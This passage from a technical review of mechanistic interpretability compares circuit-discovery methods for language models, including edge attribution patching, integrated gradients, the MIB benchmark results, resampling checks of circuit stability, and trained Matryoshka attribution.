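| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues offer two general reasons for its weak results: it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge independently. Too few examples would normally pull the score towards 0.5, not far below it, so the low score remains unexplained. The random ranking scored 0.44, which suggests that the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The test also covers only one network, which was trained to contain a tidy circuit. Networks trained without this constraint may spread the same work over many more components.

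### How poor estimates can recover a good circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended attribution patching from components to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing what component $u$ sends to a later component $v$:

$$\hat{E}_{u\to v} = (a_u' - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,(\text{input to } v)}$$

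The activation $a_u$ comes from the original prompt and $a_u'$ from the contrasting prompt. The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient, and a single backward pass scores every edge in the network.

Syed and colleagues compared this ranking with ACDC, a search method that patches edges one after another and deletes those with little effect. As the standard, they used circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. The gradient ranking recovered these circuits best on the John-and-Mary task and on completing a span of years. Yet its scores were only weakly related to the patching results, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

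These results are puzzling partly because they come from different tasks. Syed and colleagues measured the weak correlation on a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, using a smaller model. On that task, ACDC with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric beat the gradient ranking. The correlation might have been higher on the two tasks where the gradient ranking won.

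The two results would be compatible even on a single task, because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the rest. Suppose three of ten edges belong to the circuit and each has a true effect of 1, while the other seven have no effect. If the gradient estimates are 0.2, 0.2 and 5 for the circuit edges and 0 for the rest, $R^2$ is only 0.31, but the ranking still places all three circuit edges above the others.

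The edge scores on the John-and-Mary task separated in much this way. Their standard deviation was 0.14 inside the known circuit and 0.008 outside it, and only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues traced some of the worst errors to edges that carry token vectors from the input. The effect of replacing these edges levels off as the change gets larger, so the gradient overestimates it, but this doesn't stop an edge that belongs in the circuit from being recovered.

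They also conclude from the fitted line's slope of 0.53 that the method makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but that doesn't follow. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and a fitted slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The estimates and the true effects must therefore have had almost the same spread, so the slope is low mainly because the estimates are noisy.

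ACDC deletes edges in sequence, so an early decision changes the later ones. Beating ACDC therefore doesn't show that a gradient ranking beats exact measurement in general. The two methods also work well together. On the Python task, running ACDC on only the edges that the gradient ranking kept gave better results than the gradient ranking alone.

### The case for integrated gradients on edges

A circuit can contain nearly all the components of a known circuit and still fail because it lacks one essential edge. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the known John-and-Mary circuit, and its faithfulness was zero. The corresponding circuit for completing a span of years had a faithfulness of only 51%.

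They therefore tested circuits by faithfulness and replaced the single gradient with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over different blends of the inputs. In GPT-2 small, they looked for circuits that contained 1% to 2% of the edges and preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| John-and-Mary | Both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6, while exact patching passed 0.8 |
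| Completing a span of years | Integrated gradients led the single gradient by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Naming a capital's country | Integrated gradients led by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | The single gradient's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Naming a word's category | With 2,000 edges, integrated gradients reached full faithfulness and the single gradient about half |

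On the sixth task, predicting a gendered pronoun, both gradient methods fell somewhat short of exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges. The word-category result came from integrated gradients with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the metric, and exact patching did not match it. Hanna and colleagues treat this result with caution because the circuit may have left out important heads that work against the answer.

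The single gradient failed on subject–verb agreement because it gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the circuit needed. Integrated gradients ranked that edge highly. Averaging two gradients, one from each prompt, worked almost as well as integrated gradients and fell behind only on subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including gradients away from the original prompt, rather than from calculating the integral precisely.

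### Results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, applies the circuit test to four language models at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It summarises the results in two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so circuits score higher the more they help the model answer correctly. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so circuits that behave like the whole model score close to zero, the best possible value.

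The table compares edge scores from exact patching, a single gradient, and integrated gradients that blend either the inputs (IG-in) or the activations (IG-act). Random rankings have a CPR of about 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of about 0.68 to 0.75. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching only where it was fast enough.

| Task and model | Patching, CPR | Gradient, CPR | IG-in, CPR | IG-act, CPR | Patching, CMD | Gradient, CMD | IG-in, CMD | IG-act, CMD |
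|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | – | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
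| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | – | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2-2B | – | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
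| Harder science, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients with blended inputs beat the single gradient on CPR in all 11 settings. On CMD, they did better in four settings, worse in three and the same in four, and the averages were close (0.068 and 0.075). The evidence is therefore strong that integration helps find components that raise the right answer, but much weaker that it helps reproduce the model's behaviour. Blending activations instead takes more computation and was no better overall.

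Exact patching had the best scores for GPT-2 small but did poorly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for a single gradient. The small number of examples may again be part of the reason. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the separate effects of edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. However, a method that considers edges jointly, by training a mask over all of them to learn which to keep, was not the best overall either.

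The benchmark also provides evidence of circularity. It replaces discarded edges with values from a contrasting prompt. Single-gradient scores calculated with that same prompt had a better CMD than scores calculated with mean values in all 11 settings. For GPT-2 small, the CMDs were 0.03 and 0.29 respectively. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the scores and the test then use the same replacement values. In the network with the known answer, mean values did better, at 0.78 versus 0.73. That difference is small, but it suggests that part of the contrasting prompt's advantage comes from matching the test.

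Rankings of individual neurons did much worse than rankings of edges, and on CPR they were often no better than random. In this benchmark, keeping a neuron counts as keeping its share of the edges that leave its block, so the circuit grows quickly. Integrated gradients still improved the CMD for neurons in 10 of the 11 settings.

### Combining scores and filtering unstable ones

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. One team averaged three kinds of gradient score with a learned mask that started from integrated gradients. This method's CPR on the John-and-Mary task was 2.43 for GPT-2 small and 1.88 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for integrated gradients alone. Small differences between the baselines and the new methods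 mean little, because the baseline figures match those from the benchmark's public test set, while the new methods were scored on a hidden one.

Another team noticed that an edge's score could change sign from one sample of prompts to another, so they resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose sign was inconsistent. They also fixed the proportion of edges with positive scores and chose the circuit by solving an optimisation problem. The combined method had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.08 in eight settings but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, where integrated gradients had 0.14.

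### How much rankings change with prompts and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied this kind of variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so an edge's importance differs between prompts. Single-gradient estimates varied even more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

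They then used integrated gradients to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which it gives a different answer from the whole model.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average error |
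|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two lists of 20 edges with an overlap of 0.561 share about 14 edges, and two with an overlap of 0.8 share about 18. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third, which may be why it changed the circuits most. The researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the last row covers fewer tasks. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

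Changes to the method could have a much larger effect. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was tested on completing a span of years, one version of integrated gradients kept 28 edges and another kept 10. The versions differed in the replacement value and in whether they combined scores by summing or by taking the median. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet each circuit's output differed from the model's on about a fifth of prompts, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either one.

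Some of this instability may come from circuits that don't reproduce the model's behavior well. On the John-and-Mary task, the same model's circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the whole model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also count all edges equally, so the most important edges could be stable even if the others keep changing.

A researcher can check the stability of a component ranking by resampling the inputs:

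1. Score every component on each of the $n$ prompt pairs and store the scores separately.
2. Draw $n$ pairs at random with replacement, average their scores and take the top $k$ components.
3. Repeat the draw at least 100 times.
4. Calculate the average overlap between the top-$k$ lists, and how often each component appears in them.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. The check reuses stored scores, so it needs no further passes through the model. Even when the overlap is low, the appearance counts are useful because they separate components that are nearly always on the list from those near the cut-off. But resampling can't detect a consistent error. If a component is saturated on every prompt, its gradient score will be close to zero in every sample.

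### Learned features as components

The same tests apply to the directions, called features, that sparse autoencoders learn. Marks and colleagues built feature circuits from thousands of these directions instead of the model's usual components, and scored them with integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues explain that each feature connects only to features in the next layer, which keeps the number of edges manageable.

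Later results have not shown that learned features are generally better components than neurons. In another part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained masks to select the parts of an activation vector that carry a particular concept. They then replaced those parts with values from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as expected. When the concept was the answer to an easy science question, this worked in Gemma-2-2B 82% of the time with the vector's ordinary entries and 70% with autoencoder features, averaged across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85% and 74%. This test compares the units rather than ways of ranking them, but even a good ranking of features can't recover information that the features don't capture.

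*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using ordinary neurons as the units of a circuit. It also replaces integrated gradients with RelP on the benchmark and finds that RelP works well for edges between large blocks. Edin and colleagues ran the same benchmark with GIM.

### Training a ranking to pass the test

The best results on the benchmark now come from a method that learns its ranking from the circuit test. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give each component a trainable score $s_i$. At every training step, they choose a circuit size $k$ at random and calculate how much of each component to keep:

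$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the kept amounts add up to $k$. The rest of each activation comes from the contrasting prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size.

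The method is closely related to gradient scores. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of simple training gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. With further training, the scores can reflect how components work together. The final rankings differed from those of weak gradient methods mainly on MLP blocks and hardly at all on attention heads. This fits the earlier finding that attribution patching estimates many attention outputs well but often fails on MLP blocks.

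On the benchmark's hidden test set, the method had an average faithfulness score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the whole model did. They are good at producing the answer, but they can't accurately represent how strongly the model favours it.

Arora and colleagues identify two weaknesses in CPR. Very high faithfulness at one circuit size can make up for poor results at another. Large circuits also dominate the total, because circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges take up half of the range of sizes, while those with 0.1% to 1% take up less than 1%. Their alternative counts how often a circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one, and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, their standard method was better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly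 worse for others.

In October 2026, Møller and colleagues applied the same idea to insertion and deletion curves, but ranked image pixels rather than internal components. They trained a network to produce the ranking. During training, they kept a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaced the rest and rewarded rankings that preserved the classifier's confidence in its original answer. The overall score was the insertion area minus the deletion area, averaged over 1,000 photographs and four classifiers. Their method scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16.

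Success on these curves shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough to preserve the classifier's answer when the others are replaced with particular values. It does not show how much any single pixel contributes, because the method learns only an order. It also provides little independent evidence about the replacement values, because Møller and colleagues trained with black pixels, blurred pixels and random noise, then used black and blurred pixels again in the main test. On one classifier, switching the test from black to blurred pixels lowered their method's score from 0.466 to 0.261, although it still came first of the three methods compared.

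They also ran checks that their training did not target directly. The rankings changed little when they added noise to the image and almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights, as rankings should if they depend on what the classifier has learned. For internal components, a stronger check would use a replacement value that training never included, or a network whose circuit is already known.
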